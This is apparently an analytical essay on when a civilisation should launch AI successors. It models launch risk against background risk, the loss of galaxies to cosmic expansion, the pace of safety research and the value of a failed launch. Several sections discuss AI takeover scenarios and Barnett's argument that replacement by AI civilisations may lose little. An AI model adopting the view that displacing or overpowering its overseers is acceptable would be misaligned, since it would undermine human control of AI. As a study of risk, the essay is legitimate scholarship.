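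Thorstad criticised an earlier version of the model, by Aschenbrenner, for treating consumption as the source of danger, when the risks that worry pessimists most come from technology. In the 2024 version technology raises the risk directly, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this answers the criticism. Thorstad's other main objection, which is harder to answer, is that the model assumes governments choose the best safety policy, when each country gains from leaving the expense to others and voters reward quick results. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could overturn their conclusions.

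They find that faster growth usually improves the odds of survival. In their simulation, a sudden ten-year leap forward raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points, because humanity spends less time at dangerous levels of technology. This doesn't necessarily favor launching AI successors early, because the result concerns technology as a whole and the risks of being at a given level. The risk of a launch comes from taking a particular step, and they find that speed has an ambiguous effect on risks of that kind. A society could also improve other technologies, such as vaccines, without building AI successors.

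The curve weakens Binder's result that launching is eventually right however dangerous it is. If humanity has a 65% chance of lasting without AI successors, and that future would be as good as one with them, a launch that always carried a 50% risk would be a mistake. A safer launch could still be worthwhile. If the background risk followed the simulated curve, the stopping rule for our example would give a launch in about 25 years, when the launch risk would be 1.6%. This is probably somewhat early, because the curve covers all human-made risks, including AI.

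The value of a future without AI successors is a separate question, and it can outweigh every other consideration. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) compares the total welfare of futures with and without transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake the economy. If the total without it is infinite, a planner refuses to build any AI that would cause extinction at a finite date, however distant. Binder's model instead sets the value of the future without transformative AI to zero.

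Waiting forever can also become the best choice again if the background risk falls over time. Suppose the background risk starts at 0.1% and falls at 5% a year while the launch risk falls at 10%. There is still a best launch date, but it moves from year 30 to about year 60. If the background risk falls at 15% a year instead, the danger of waiting shrinks faster than the gains from safety research, so a later launch is always better. The decline in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, eventually about 0.4% a year, is far too slow for this. Even a perfectly safe civilisation would lose something by waiting, because the expansion of the universe would keep carrying galaxies out of its reach.

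## What is lost each year as the universe expands

The expansion of space is speeding up. Astronomers discovered this in the late 1990s and call whatever causes it "dark energy". Gravity holds neighbouring galaxies together, but more distant ones are moving away from us. A spacecraft that left today for a galaxy far enough away would never arrive, because the remaining distance would grow faster than even light could cover it.

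Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that light leaving Earth today can only reach galaxies that are now within 16.5 billion light years. Cosmologists call this boundary the *event horizon*, and Ord calls the region inside it the *affectable universe*. This region contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those we can observe. A galaxy stays visible after it crosses the boundary because we see light it gave off long ago. Davis (2026) notes in *The Expanding Universe* that most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field have already crossed.

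### One part in five billion

Each year, galaxies at the edge of the affectable universe drift about one light year past the event horizon. The volume of a sphere depends on the cube of its radius, so an outer layer one light year thick makes up about three parts in 16.5 billion of a sphere with a radius of 16.5 billion light years. Ord gives the loss as roughly one part in 5 billion a year, or about three galaxies. The fraction lost each year, about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, is the *cosmic loss rate*, λ.

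The rate of loss will stay nearly constant for a very long time, because the event horizon will only grow to about 17.3 billion light years. By Ord's figures, a delay of a million years loses about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies, 100 million years loses 2%, and a billion years loses 20%.

Stars also burn out while a civilisation waits, but this may matter much less. A star radiates less than 0.1% of its mass as light. Dropping matter into a black hole can turn 5.7% of the matter's mass into light, so a civilisation that could do this would lose very little when stars burn out. One that depended on starlight would lose more, though the smallest stars burn for trillions of years.

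The AI researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar figure in a 2013 post that shares its title with Bostrom's paper, *Astronomical Waste*. He argues only from the age of the universe, which is more than 10 billion years. If some natural process were destroying the universe's potential much faster than one part in 10 billion a year, it would probably have destroyed most of it already. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on astronomical waste, the known processes are slow enough to fall roughly within this limit.

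Christiano's argument covers processes that nobody has discovered yet, but it is weaker evidence than a measurement because nobody could ask the question in a universe that had already become uninhabitable.

Losing three galaxies a year means losing thousands of stars every second, but Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, rejects "a grand strategy of haste" because only the relative loss matters. The size of the future cancels out, as it does with Bostrom's population estimates. Cutting the risk of losing all 20 billion galaxies by one part in 5 billion saves about four galaxies on average, roughly as many as a year's delay loses.

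If value has a ceiling, or if additional galaxies matter less once a civilisation has billions of them, λ overstates the loss.

### When a perfectly safe civilisation should launch

The stopping rule for background risk needs only a small change to include cosmic loss. Compared with a launch today that was certain to succeed, a launch after t years has an expected value of

e^(−rt) × e^(−λt) × (1 − p(t)).

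The two yearly losses combine into a single *cost of waiting*, c = r + λ. The best time to launch is when the launch risk has fallen to

p = c / (c + γ).

Suppose that nothing threatens humanity while it waits, so r = 0. As before, the launch risk starts at 20% and safety research reduces it by 10% a year. Under the rule, the launch then happens once the risk has fallen to about two in a billion, a hundred-millionth of its starting level. That takes ln(10⁸) / 0.1, or about 184 years.

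At that point, another year of research would remove a tenth of the remaining risk, or one part in 5 billion, the same amount that expansion would take away that year. About 550 galaxies would have drifted out of reach during the wait. If expansion took away one part in 10 billion each year, as Christiano estimates, the wait would be about 191 years.

Cosmic loss barely affects a civilisation that faces any other appreciable danger. Even a natural extinction risk of one in a million a year is 5,000 times larger than λ. Expansion matters more if a civilisation can keep making itself safer. In the earlier example, where the background risk fell by 15% a year, a later launch was always better. Adding λ brings back a best launch date, again after about 184 years, because a civilisation can't slow the expansion by growing wiser or more peaceful.

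Expansion, like background risk, limits how long it can be worth waiting. If the starting risk is 20%, the limit is about 1.1 billion years, by which time expansion alone would have put 20% of the galaxies out of reach.

At this rate of loss, cutting the launch risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of up to 50 million years, five times Bostrom's rough figure. The best wait is much shorter, but it could still be nearly 14,000 years if research reduced the launch risk by only 0.1% a year. So cosmic loss rules out waiting forever in this model, but the best wait can still be far longer than any human institution has lasted.

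### Slower ships and different universes

Travelling below the speed of light makes little difference to λ. A civilisation whose ships sustain 10% of light speed can go only a tenth as far as light, and so reach about a thousandth as much matter. But the region it can reach shrinks by the same fraction each year as the region light can reach. Ord finds that this holds for speeds above about 2% of light speed. Below about 0.2%, a civilisation may be unable to leave the Milky Way, in which case it loses nothing to the expansion.

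Waiting could even increase the number of galaxies within reach if it led to faster ships. The forum post *To reduce astronomical waste* suggests that the need to brake at the destination limits ships to about 50% of light speed with nuclear fission and about 80% with fusion. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) estimates that going from 50% to 80% would multiply the reachable mass by more than six. Waiting a million years for the better engine would lose only 0.02% of the reachable mass.

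In about 150 billion years, the only galaxies still within reach will be those of the Local Group, the Milky Way and the 54 other galaxies bound to it by gravity. They make up about one in 360 million of the galaxies reachable today. Expansion can't carry the Local Group's galaxies away, so any losses after that would come from stars going dark and, much later, perhaps from matter decaying.

Someone who cared only about the Local Group could therefore use a much lower λ from the start. But if λ were one part in a trillion, the best wait in the example would increase only from 184 years to about 237.

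The standard model of cosmology could also be wrong. Davis reports hints from two large surveys that dark energy may change over time. Ord's conclusions would stay roughly the same if the expansion kept accelerating, even at a somewhat lower rate. If the acceleration stopped, a civilisation might eventually be able to reach any number of galaxies, and delay might not put any permanently out of range. If dark energy instead grew strong enough, the expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies and even atoms in a "Big Rip". A civilisation would then have a firm deadline and much less reason for patience, though Davis considers this outcome unlikely.

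### If someone else gets there first

Ord calculates the loss rate as if no other civilisation were claiming galaxies. Olson (2017), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, models what happens if another civilisation is claiming them, and assumes that the first to reach a galaxy keeps it.

Suppose humanity sees another civilisation starting to expand 3 billion light years away, and both can spread at 90% of light speed. While the light was on its way to Earth, the other civilisation covered 90% of the distance, so its frontier is now 300 million light years away. By Olson's formula, humanity could claim 6% of the volume it could have claimed without a rival, even if it set out at once.

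Delay would also do much more harm than in an empty universe. In the same formula, starting a year later loses humanity about three parts in a billion of what it could still claim, about 15 times the usual rate. The frontier would reach Earth after about 330 million years. In the stopping-rule example, the higher loss would shorten the best wait from 184 years to about 157.

Better technology can also make up for a late start in a race. In *Space races* (2018), Sandberg calculates that over a billion light years, a ship that leaves a year later still arrives first if it is about one part in a billion faster. In Olson's earlier paper, *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014), a civilisation claims more with a faster strategy and a longer delay if it adopts that strategy early enough. But once others have claimed much of the universe, it does better by starting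 sooner at a lower speed.

Nobody has found an expanding civilisation, and Olson argues that if they exist they must be very rare, because otherwise one would probably have reached our galaxy already. An undetected rival could still make the true λ higher than Ord's. On the impersonal view, whether galaxies taken by a rival count as a loss depends on what the rival did with them, since its members might have worthwhile lives too.

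### Claiming galaxies early and using them late

Sandberg and colleagues offer a reason why a civilisation might want to wait more than a trillion years. Under Landauer's principle, a law of physics, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information is proportional to the temperature. The faint radiation that fills space is now 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. It is cooling as the universe expands, and will reach a floor of about 10⁻³⁰ degrees in 1.4 trillion years.

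A civilisation that saved its energy until then could, on their estimate, perform up to 10³⁰ times as much computation. Converting the mass of the Earth into energy then would power more computation than using up the whole observable universe today. They suggest that alien civilisations might be hard to see because they are lying dormant until the universe gets colder. Because of the temperature floor, such a civilisation would eventually have no reason to keep waiting, so it would avoid Koopmans's "indefinitely postponed splurge".

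This argument concerns when to use resources, not when to claim them, so it isn't a reason to postpone the launch of AI successors. Sandberg and colleagues expect a civilisation to expand first and go dormant afterwards. If it instead lay dormant at home for a trillion years, only the Local Group would be within reach when it woke.

Even the case for using resources late is doubtful. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) argue in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* that erasing information doesn't require the background radiation. Erasing a bit moves disorder somewhere else, and Sandberg and colleagues assume that it has to go into that radiation. But the universe is full of matter that is not yet evenly mixed or at a uniform temperature. Such matter can absorb one bit of disorder for every bit erased, at any time and however warm the background is.

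A civilisation would gain from waiting only after it had taken control of all the matter it could reach and used up these differences. Bennett and colleagues conclude that the universe's cooling is another reason to take control of as much matter as possible. Both sides therefore favour claiming resources early, and λ measures delay in claiming them.

In principle, humanity could send out simple probes to claim galaxies while it postponed the launch of AI successors. That would avoid much of the cosmic loss from waiting. But machines able to cross intergalactic space, copy themselves and hold a galaxy for whoever came later might already be AI successors, and launching them might carry much of the same risk.

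If Sandberg and colleagues are right, distant galaxies would also matter much less for some goals. Suppose the goal is one enormous computation whose parts must come together in one place. Even neighbouring groups of galaxies would have to send their results within about 150 billion years, while space was still relatively warm. Ord estimates that a single galaxy working 500 billion years from now could do about as much as a billion galaxies working before that deadline, so losing distant galaxies would hardly affect the project. But if the goal is for many separate populations to live good lives, every galaxy still counts, because the populations don't need to stay in contact.

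### When delay also postpones the end

The universe's expansion doesn't depend on human progress, but the date of humanity's end might. In Ord's framework, delaying all progress loses good years only if that date is fixed. If humanity will bring about its own end, delaying progress by a year also postpones the end by a year, adding another year like the present.

In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord applies the same distinction to advancing all human progress by a year. If humanity will cause its own end, that would also happen a year earlier, so people would lose a year at today's quality of life and get nothing in return. Ord compares this to skipping a good early song on an album that keeps improving. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

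A civilisation therefore can't tell whether delay is harmful overall without some idea of what will eventually end it. This also determines when λ applies. A civilisation that lasts for billions of years will lose galaxies if it starts late, because the universe keeps expanding in the meantime. But if a civilisation will inevitably destroy itself a million years after launch, it can't even reach the Andromeda galaxy, which is about 2.5 million light years away, so it could never have used the galaxies that cross the event horizon. Launching a year later would delay its whole million-year history by a year and lose almost nothing.

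Unlike a delay to all progress, a pause on AI successors alone would let other technologies keep advancing, along with any dangers they bring. If one of them were going to cause a catastrophe on a date that did not depend on AI, the pause would not postpone it, and would leave less time in which AI successors might help prevent it.

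## How quickly safety improves, and when further gains stop mattering

The waits calculated so far assume that safety research removes the same proportion of the launch risk every year. On that assumption, a civilisation that faced no danger except cosmic expansion would launch after 184 years with almost no risk left. But research often slows once people have solved the easier problems. If safety research slows in this way, the same civilisation might do best to wait millions of years, and would still face a higher risk when it launched.

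### Four curves that start out alike

If safety progress slows over time, waiting is worthwhile as long as the yearly fall in p(t), divided by 1 − p(t), is larger than c, the yearly loss from waiting. The table applies this rule to four curves for p(t) that all start at 20%, with c set either to 0.1% a year, the higher estimate of background risk, or to the cosmic loss rate alone.

| How the launch risk falls | Formula | Best wait and residual risk, c = 0.1% a year | Best wait and residual risk, c = 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year |
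|---|---|---|---|
| Steadily, by 10% a year | 0.2 × e^(−0.1t) | 30 years, 1% | 184 years, two in a billion |
| Reciprocal | 0.2 / (1 + t/10) | 36 years, 4.4% | about 100,000 years, 0.002% |
| Logarithmic | 0.2 / (1 + ln(1 + t/10)) | 29 years, 8.5% | about 5 million years, 1.4% |
| By 10% a year towards a floor of 1% | 0.01 + 0.19 × e^(−0.1t) | 30 years, 2% | 184 years, 1% |

The curves are illustrations, not forecasts. On the reciprocal curve, the risk halves in 10 years but takes 90 years to fall to a tenth of its starting level. On the logarithmic curve, it halves in 17 years and takes 191 years to fall to a quarter.

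Early experience would barely help a civilisation tell which curve it was on, because after one year all four curves give a launch risk between 18.1% and 18.3%. Yet if cosmic expansion is the only loss from waiting, the best wait could be two centuries or five million years, depending on the curve.

The five-million-year wait is reasonable if risk follows the logarithmic curve. The launch risk would still be 5% after 184 years. Waiting the rest of the five million years would lower it to 1.4% and lose only about 0.1% of the reachable galaxies.

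With a modest background risk, the length of the wait depends much less on the shape of the curve. At 0.1% a year, all four waits are about three decades, and at the 0.04% implied by the tournament experts' forecasts, they range from 39 to 62 years. At the superforecasters' 0.008%, the wait is still about 150 years on the reciprocal curve and 166 on the logarithmic one. Even if nature were the only threat, at one in a million a year, the longest wait would shrink from five million years to about 4,200.

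The risk remaining at launch still depends heavily on how safety improves over time. A civilisation that loses 0.1% a year should launch once the risk falls to 1% if progress is steady, but at 8.5% if progress is logarithmic. In the logarithmic case, further research would reduce the risk too little to make up for the danger of waiting.

### Risk that waiting cannot remove

The 1% floor on risk hardly changes how long it is best to wait. It adds the same risk to a launch next year as to one in a thousand years, so it gives no reason to delay. A higher floor shortens the wait slightly, because there is less risk for research to remove. With a floor of 10% and a loss of 0.1% a year from waiting, the best time to launch is after about 24 years, when the risk is about 11%. Whether to launch at all at that risk depends on what a future without AI successors would be worth.

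A floor also creates a problem for a civilisation that commits to launch once the risk reaches a set level. Suppose it chooses 1%, which is right for steady progress and a background risk of 0.1%. If progress turns out to be reciprocal, the civilisation will wait 190 years. If progress is logarithmic, it will wait 1.8 billion years, longer than the Earth is likely to stay habitable. If the risk has a floor of 1%, the civilisation will wait forever. A safer commitment would also include a rule for stalled progress, such as allowing a launch once a decade of research removes no more risk than the decade adds.

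Gan describes a similar problem for a regulator who promises both a ceiling on danger and a limit on delay. In Gan's example, the most advanced model would be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows if nobody did any safety research, so research would have to halve the danger almost six times. Even if a company devoted all its computing power to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of at least 17 of the 30 months available. If research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy would let the regulator keep both promises.

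### When the progress is likely to come

Estimates of the pace of safety research are mostly guesses. *How do AI timelines affect existential risk* guesses that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, lowers the risk by about one percentage point a year. Diminishing returns would slow progress, but more researchers might join, and their work might become more relevant as they learned what the first superintelligent systems would look like. If the risk fell from 20% at that constant rate, research would eliminate it in 20 years. The best wait would then be 20 years for either level of added risk in the table, because research would remove far more risk each year than waiting would add.

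Gan's example assumes much faster progress. It is based on the AI Futures Project's judgement that strict safety rules could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%, and Gan represents those rules as a year-long pause. This implies that a month of research removes 8.3% of the danger. At that pace, a civilisation starting at a 20% risk, with a background risk of 0.1%, would wait about five years instead of 30.

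Bostrom expects the pace of safety progress to change sharply when artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks) becomes available. Before then, researchers can study only weaker systems, so he assumes moderate progress of 5% or 10% a year. Once AGI exists, but before anyone releases it widely, they can examine the system itself and use it to speed up their work. In his scenarios, the risk then falls at 70% a year for about four months and at 25% a year for the next year. Progress returns to 5% or 10% a year for five years, then drops to 2% a year indefinitely.

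On these figures, safety work achieves as much in the first 1.3 years after AGI arrives as in almost 13 years of earlier work at 5% a year. A pause therefore does far more good just before release than earlier. Bostrom's advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to develop AGI quickly and then slow down before releasing it.

If the launch risk is 20% when AGI arrives, it falls to about 10% after 1.3 years and, in the slower scenario, to 8% after 6.3 years. The risk then takes 34 years to halve. With a background risk of 0.1%, the stopping rule sets the launch at 33 years, when the launch risk is 4.7%. If only cosmic loss is counted, the rule sets it at about 790 years. Bostrom gets 1.3 years for this scenario, mainly because he counts the deaths of people now alive and discounts later years.

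The arrival of AGI could also make waiting more dangerous. Bostrom mentions that systems close to AGI might help people make biological weapons or provoke a major war. If such dangers raised the expected loss from waiting to 1% a year, the best wait in the same example would fall from 33 years to 1.3, and the risk at launch would be about 10%. So waiting may be most dangerous in the same years that research is most productive.

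### Letting the evidence decide

A civilisation may not know its launch risk. In another of Bostrom's models, the risk when AGI arrives is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Each time safety work lowers the risk by another fifth, researchers test the system, which fails with a probability equal to its current risk.

By the time of the first test, the average risk has fallen from 50% to 40%. A pass then lowers the best estimate to about 24%, and a fail raises it to about 64%. The tests are good at identifying terrible systems but bad at finer distinctions. A system with a 10% risk passes nine times out of ten and one with a 20% risk passes eight times out of ten, so a few passes do little to show which of the two risks a system has.

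When tests are available, the best policy makes the launch date depend on their results. In Bostrom's scenario where AGI already exists and later progress is slow, the average wait under the best policy is 1.4 years if the initial risk was 1% and almost nine years if it was 99%. Without tests, a civilisation would have to choose one date for both cases.

Testing can lengthen or shorten the wait before launch. In that scenario, it raises the average wait from 3.9 years to 5.1 and lowers the average risk at launch from 23% to 21%. In a scenario with faster progress in the middle years, it shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the risk from 15% to 17%. Testing improves the expected outcome in both scenarios, as Bostrom measures it, because launches come early when the evidence is good and late when it is bad.

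Bostrom adds that tests are of little use unless decision-makers will act on the results. If they order more research after every failure and another test after every pass, they will wait forever.

### What it is worth to keep the choice open

Waiting for evidence can be worthwhile even if it doesn't make a launch safer. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, made this point about land that people can develop but can't restore. If they may later learn that the land is more valuable in its natural state, they have an extra reason not to build yet. Economists call this extra value of waiting *quasi-option value*. The OECD gives three conditions for it: uncertainty, an irreversible decision, and a chance to learn more.

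Suppose that launching AI successors is equally likely to be perfectly safe or to carry a 40% risk that no research can reduce, and that a future without them would be worth 75% as much as a successful launch. Launching now is then worth 80% of a successful launch on average, and never launching is worth 75%. But a civilisation that first finds out which case it is in can launch only if it is safe, which is worth 87.5% on average. If waiting reduces the value of the future by 0.1% a year, the civilisation should be willing to wait almost 90 years for the answer.

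The information is valuable only because it might change the decision. If a future without AI successors were worth 50% of a successful launch, even a launch with a 40% risk would be better than none. The civilisation would launch regardless of what it learned, so it would have no reason to wait. Quasi-option value therefore can't justify an endless delay, because it runs out once researchers are unlikely to discover anything that would change the decision.

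How the information arrives also matters. Arrow and Fisher assumed that people would learn about the land over time whether or not they developed it, as Hanemann (1985) explains in *Quasi-Option Value*. With AI, people may have to build systems to learn how dangerous those systems are. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models both kinds of learning and favours "adaptive speed limits", which restrain development while leaving room to learn from it. It judges that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on "giant AI experiments" was premature in hindsight, because building larger systems has since taught people a great deal without causing significant harm.

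Researchers can learn by building AI successors only up to a point, because they would learn from a failed launch too late. As a compromise, they could build the system and study it before releasing it, as Bostrom's phases suggest. That works only if they can keep it contained while they study it.

### Whether tiny risks can be ignored

If cosmic loss is the only loss counted and safety improves steadily, the best plan is to keep waiting until the launch risk is about two in a billion. *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020) shows that it is surprisingly hard to find a good rule for ignoring risks this small, though many people would say a civilisation can ignore them.

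In their main example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of ten years. He keeps offering further exchanges, each of which multiplies the years by ten and cuts the probability by a thousandth of its value. Every exchange looks good. But after 50,000 of them, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living any longer, and soon dies.

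Beckstead and Thomas call a theory *reckless* if it accepts the whole series. On such a theory, any certain benefit is worth giving up for a tiny chance of a large enough prize. A *timid* theory rejects some step in the series, which means that at that step even an arbitrarily large increase in the prize can't make up for a slight drop in probability. The only other option is to deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

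Astronomical-stakes arguments can easily become reckless when delay harms people now alive. Suppose a year's delay would certainly lead to a million deaths and would lower the chance of extinction by one in a trillion. If the future would contain 10¹⁴ people without extinction, the delay saves only 100 lives on average and isn't worth it, but if it would contain 10³⁸, the delay saves 10²⁶. Under a reckless theory, any reduction in risk, however small, justifies any harm to the present if the future is big enough.

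Timidity avoids this, but it can make the wait longer. If delay loses only a few galaxies, a timid civilisation may refuse to accept even slightly more launch risk to reach them. Timid theories have strange implications elsewhere. If value has an upper limit, the importance of helping a billion poor people could depend on how well life has gone in distant galaxies, because enough happiness there would bring the total close to the limit.

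Infinite value is also a problem for reckless theories, which Beckstead and Thomas argue will prefer any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any finite payoff. A civilisation that followed such a theory and thought a successful launch might be infinitely valuable would be like Gracely's prisoner, for whom no finite loss could outweigh a better chance of heaven. It would not stop waiting because it was losing galaxies, if the remaining ones could still hold infinite value, but it would stop because of background risk, which lowers its chance of ever getting the infinite payoff.

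Ignoring every probability below some threshold does not reliably avoid these problems, because the result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Suppose a civilisation ignores any change in risk smaller than one in a billion, and its launch risk is five in a billion and falling by 10% a year. Each year of research removes too little risk to count, but a decade removes about three in a billion, which counts. The decision to wait then depends on whether the civilisation plans by the year or by the decade.

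Beckstead and Thomas suggest a better version, *tail discounting*, which ignores the most extreme outcomes once their combined probability is small enough, except to break ties. With a threshold of one in a million, a civilisation would launch after 122 years instead of 184 if progress is steady and cosmic loss is the only downside of waiting. But if waiting had no downside, all dates after year 122 would be tied, the tie-breaker would favour the lower risk, and the civilisation would again wait forever. Near the threshold, tail discounting also makes an almost imperceptible difference in probability matter more than any number of lives, which Beckstead and Thomas don't find plausible either.

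### Changes too small to measure

The longest waits depend on risk reductions too small for anyone to detect. Using tests like Bostrom's, researchers would need roughly 3,000 independent trials of each version of a system to be reasonably sure that a year's work had lowered its risk from 20% to 18%. At a risk of two in a billion, they would need hundreds of billions of trials to detect the same proportional reduction. Real launches can't provide this evidence, because a civilisation might not survive its first failure.

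An estimate as low as two in a billion is also less certain than it looks. If there is one chance in 1,000 that the theory behind it is wrong and the true risk is 10%, that possibility alone adds a risk of one in 10,000, which is 50,000 times the original estimate. More research can't bring the estimated risk below one in 10,000 unless it can expose such a mistake.

A civilisation can tell when such small safety gains have stopped mattering without measuring them. Even if more research removed all the remaining launch risk p, it would justify waiting at most about p/c years, where c is the fraction of the future's value lost with each year of waiting. If c is 0.1%, a launch risk of 1% justifies at most another ten years, and a risk of 0.01% at most another five weeks. If cosmic loss were the only loss from waiting, a risk of 0.01% could still justify up to 500,000 years. But to rely on that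 figure, a civilisation would have to know that its yearly risk from everything else was far below one in five billion, which would be at least as hard to measure as the launch risk.

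## When a failed successor is not worth nothing

The stopping rule has so far counted a failed launch as the loss of the entire future. That assumption fits an asteroid that sterilises the Earth better than AI systems able to overpower humanity, because the AI systems would still exist afterwards. If they went on to do something worthwhile, a failed launch would lose less than everything, and there would be less reason to wait. But the reason to wait would be stronger if they filled the galaxies with suffering, since that would be worse than an empty universe.

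### Replacement instead of extinction

Barnett calls an AI takeover "a catastrophe of replacement". The AI systems that destroyed humanity would probably build their own civilisation, which could spread to other stars much as a human one might have. On the impersonal view, the loss would then be only the difference in value between the two civilisations. Barnett regards the deaths of everyone alive as an absolute disaster, but a separate one, to be weighed without the future lives in Bostrom's argument.

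MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, accepts part of this. Someone who thinks an AI takeover would be bad for the long-term future must judge that an AI civilisation would be worse than a human one, not just that a civilisation is better than an empty universe. MacAskill expects most readers to make that judgement, but compares it to judging whether the far future would go better under American or Chinese dominance.

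Some failures would leave no civilisation at all. Toby Tremlett, replying to Barnett, gives the example of people using AI to make a biological weapon before machines can manage without human workers. If the weapon killed everyone, the power stations would fail and the AI would stop running too.

### What the successors might be like

The most common objection to Barnett is that the successors might not be conscious. They could build an advanced civilisation with nobody in it to enjoy anything, which Bostrom has called "a Disneyland without children". Barnett thinks this objection wrongly assumes that only biological brains can produce experiences that matter. In an earlier post, *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), Barnett points out that octopuses and humans are both widely thought to be conscious, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more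 than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved twice, it may arise in most sufficiently complex minds.

That is some evidence that AI successors could be conscious, but animals evolved under pressures that AI systems may not share. Dylan Richardson, another of Barnett's critics, thinks AI minds could be much stranger than ours. AI successors might have only brief flashes of experience that end with each task, or form a single vast mind instead of a population.

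Conscious successors might still want things of little value. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* quotes Paul Christiano, who compares AI systems to corporations rather than children and imagines an "automated PepsiCo" spreading through the universe, pursuing something like profit. Barnett replies that achieving an odd goal can still bring satisfaction, and he sees little moral difference between a person wanting a luxury watch and an AI wanting a paperclip. AI systems trained on human writing would also probably absorb many human ideas about what matters. The human standard is also low, since few people want to fill the universe with happy beings and most would spend new wealth on themselves and their families.

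Barnett's point about humans is strong, but it doesn't show that the two civilisations would be about equally good. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in an essay that the best uses of matter and energy probably produce far more value than almost any others. If so, a civilisation that created happiness only as a by-product might achieve very little of the possible value. Which civilisation was better would depend on which was more likely to contain someone who aimed at the best uses and had the resources to pursue them.

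The successors could also suffer. Richardson mentions the possibility of minds whose agony only human approval relieves, and it would be terrible to leave such minds running after humans had gone. MacAskill estimates that suffering deserves four to ten times as much weight as happiness, although he expects future civilisations to create bad things less often than they miss chances to create good ones.

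Keeping humans in charge might let us put off these questions until someone can answer them. If strange AI systems turned out to have wonderful lives, people could still create them later, but could not reverse a takeover. Barnett objects that this option is worth having only if humans would use it well.

### Putting failure into the stopping rule

Let v be the value of a failed launch as a share of the value of a good one. If failed successors are worthless, v is 0, and if they are as good as the intended ones, v is 1. A negative v means that they make the universe worse than an empty one. A launch after t years then has an expected value of

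e^(−ct) × (1 − p(t) + v × p(t)).

The part in brackets equals 1 − (1 − v) × p(t), so a failure that loses only part of the value works like a smaller risk of losing all of it. The best time to launch is when the launch risk has fallen to

p = c / ((c + γ)(1 − v)).

If the formula gives more than 1, no launch risk is high enough to justify waiting.

Suppose again that waiting loses 0.1% of the future's value each year, and that research cuts the launch risk, initially 20%, by a tenth each year. If failed successors are worthless, the civilisation should launch after 30 years, at a risk of about 1%. If v is 0.9, a failure loses a tenth of the value, so a 10% risk of failure does the same expected harm as a 1% risk of losing everything. The civilisation should then launch after seven years, at a risk of about 10%.

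If v is −1, failed successors do as much harm as successful ones would have done good. Each failure loses a good future and adds an equally bad one, so it counts double. The civilisation should wait until the risk is about 0.5%, which takes 37 years. If failed successors produced as much suffering as successful ones would have produced happiness, MacAskill's weights would put v between −4 and −10, and the wait would be 46 to 54 years.

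Nobody knows v, but a civilisation that maximises expected value can use its average estimate. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that failed successors would be just as good as the intended ones, and a 10% chance that they would be ten times as bad as the intended ones are good. Its average estimate of v is −0.1, so it should wait slightly longer than if it were sure they would be worthless. Believing that AI successors would probably be fine is therefore not enough reason to launch early.

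The result in Binder's model that launching is eventually right, however dangerous it is, can also fail when v is negative. If v is −1 and research can't bring the launch risk below 50%, the expected value of launching is never above zero, so launching is no better than certain extinction from some other cause.

MacAskill points out that other catastrophes may not destroy all of the future's value either. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he thinks there is around a 50% chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe. Together these guesses imply at least a 75% chance that another civilisation would take humanity's place. If the replacements were as good as humanity's successors would have been, extinction would lose at most a quarter of the future's expected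 value.

Waiting would then be less dangerous than it looked. With a background risk of 0.1% a year and worthless failed successors, the best wait would rise from 30 years to about 44. But if a failed launch also preserved 75% of the value, both losses would shrink by the same proportion and the best wait would return to 30 years. The best wait therefore depends partly on how much value would remain after a failed launch compared with other disasters. A failed launch might be worse because hostile AI successors, unlike a pandemic, could stop aliens from settling the galaxies humanity left empty.

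### Whether delay makes a lasting difference

Barnett argues that even if AI successors would be much worse than humans, a delay is valuable on a cosmic scale only if it permanently changes what happens. It might only postpone AI systems taking control. Barnett notes that almost nobody would accept a disastrous war because someone had calculated that it would bring enormous benefits over the next billion years, and sees no reason to trust such forecasts more when they concern AI.

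David Denkenberger replied that the long-term stakes would disappear only if the two futures were equal in value to within one part in a billion. Barnett answered that Denkenberger was comparing a universe permanently under human control with one permanently under AI control. If humans would lose control eventually anyway, preventing a takeover only delays the loss by a time that is brief by astronomical standards. Denkenberger also expects humans to lose control eventually, but he isn't certain. He argued that even if the chance were 99%, the other 1% would leave astronomical stakes.

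Suppose that even after a good launch, there is a 99% chance that successors of the failed kind soon take over. If those successors are worthless, all the expected value lies in the remaining 1%, and a failed launch loses all of it, so the best wait under the stopping rule is still 30 years.

If failed successors are half as valuable as good ones, Barnett's argument is much stronger. A good launch is then worth 50.5% of a permanently good future on average and a failed one 50%, so failure loses only about 1% of a good launch's value. If waiting brings a yearly loss of 0.1%, the civilisation should launch at once, whatever the risk. But if the only loss from waiting is due to cosmic expansion, that 1% still justifies waiting about 138 years. Denkenberger is right that the stakes remain astronomical, but this doesn't always favour delay when waiting also puts them at risk.

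MacAskill doubts that the effects of everything people do now will fade over time. He compares history to a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves unpredictably for a while and then settles in one slot. Rulers have never controlled the distant future because they die and can't determine the values of those who replace them. AI-run institutions, extremely long lives and the power to design new beings could remove those limits, perhaps within decades.

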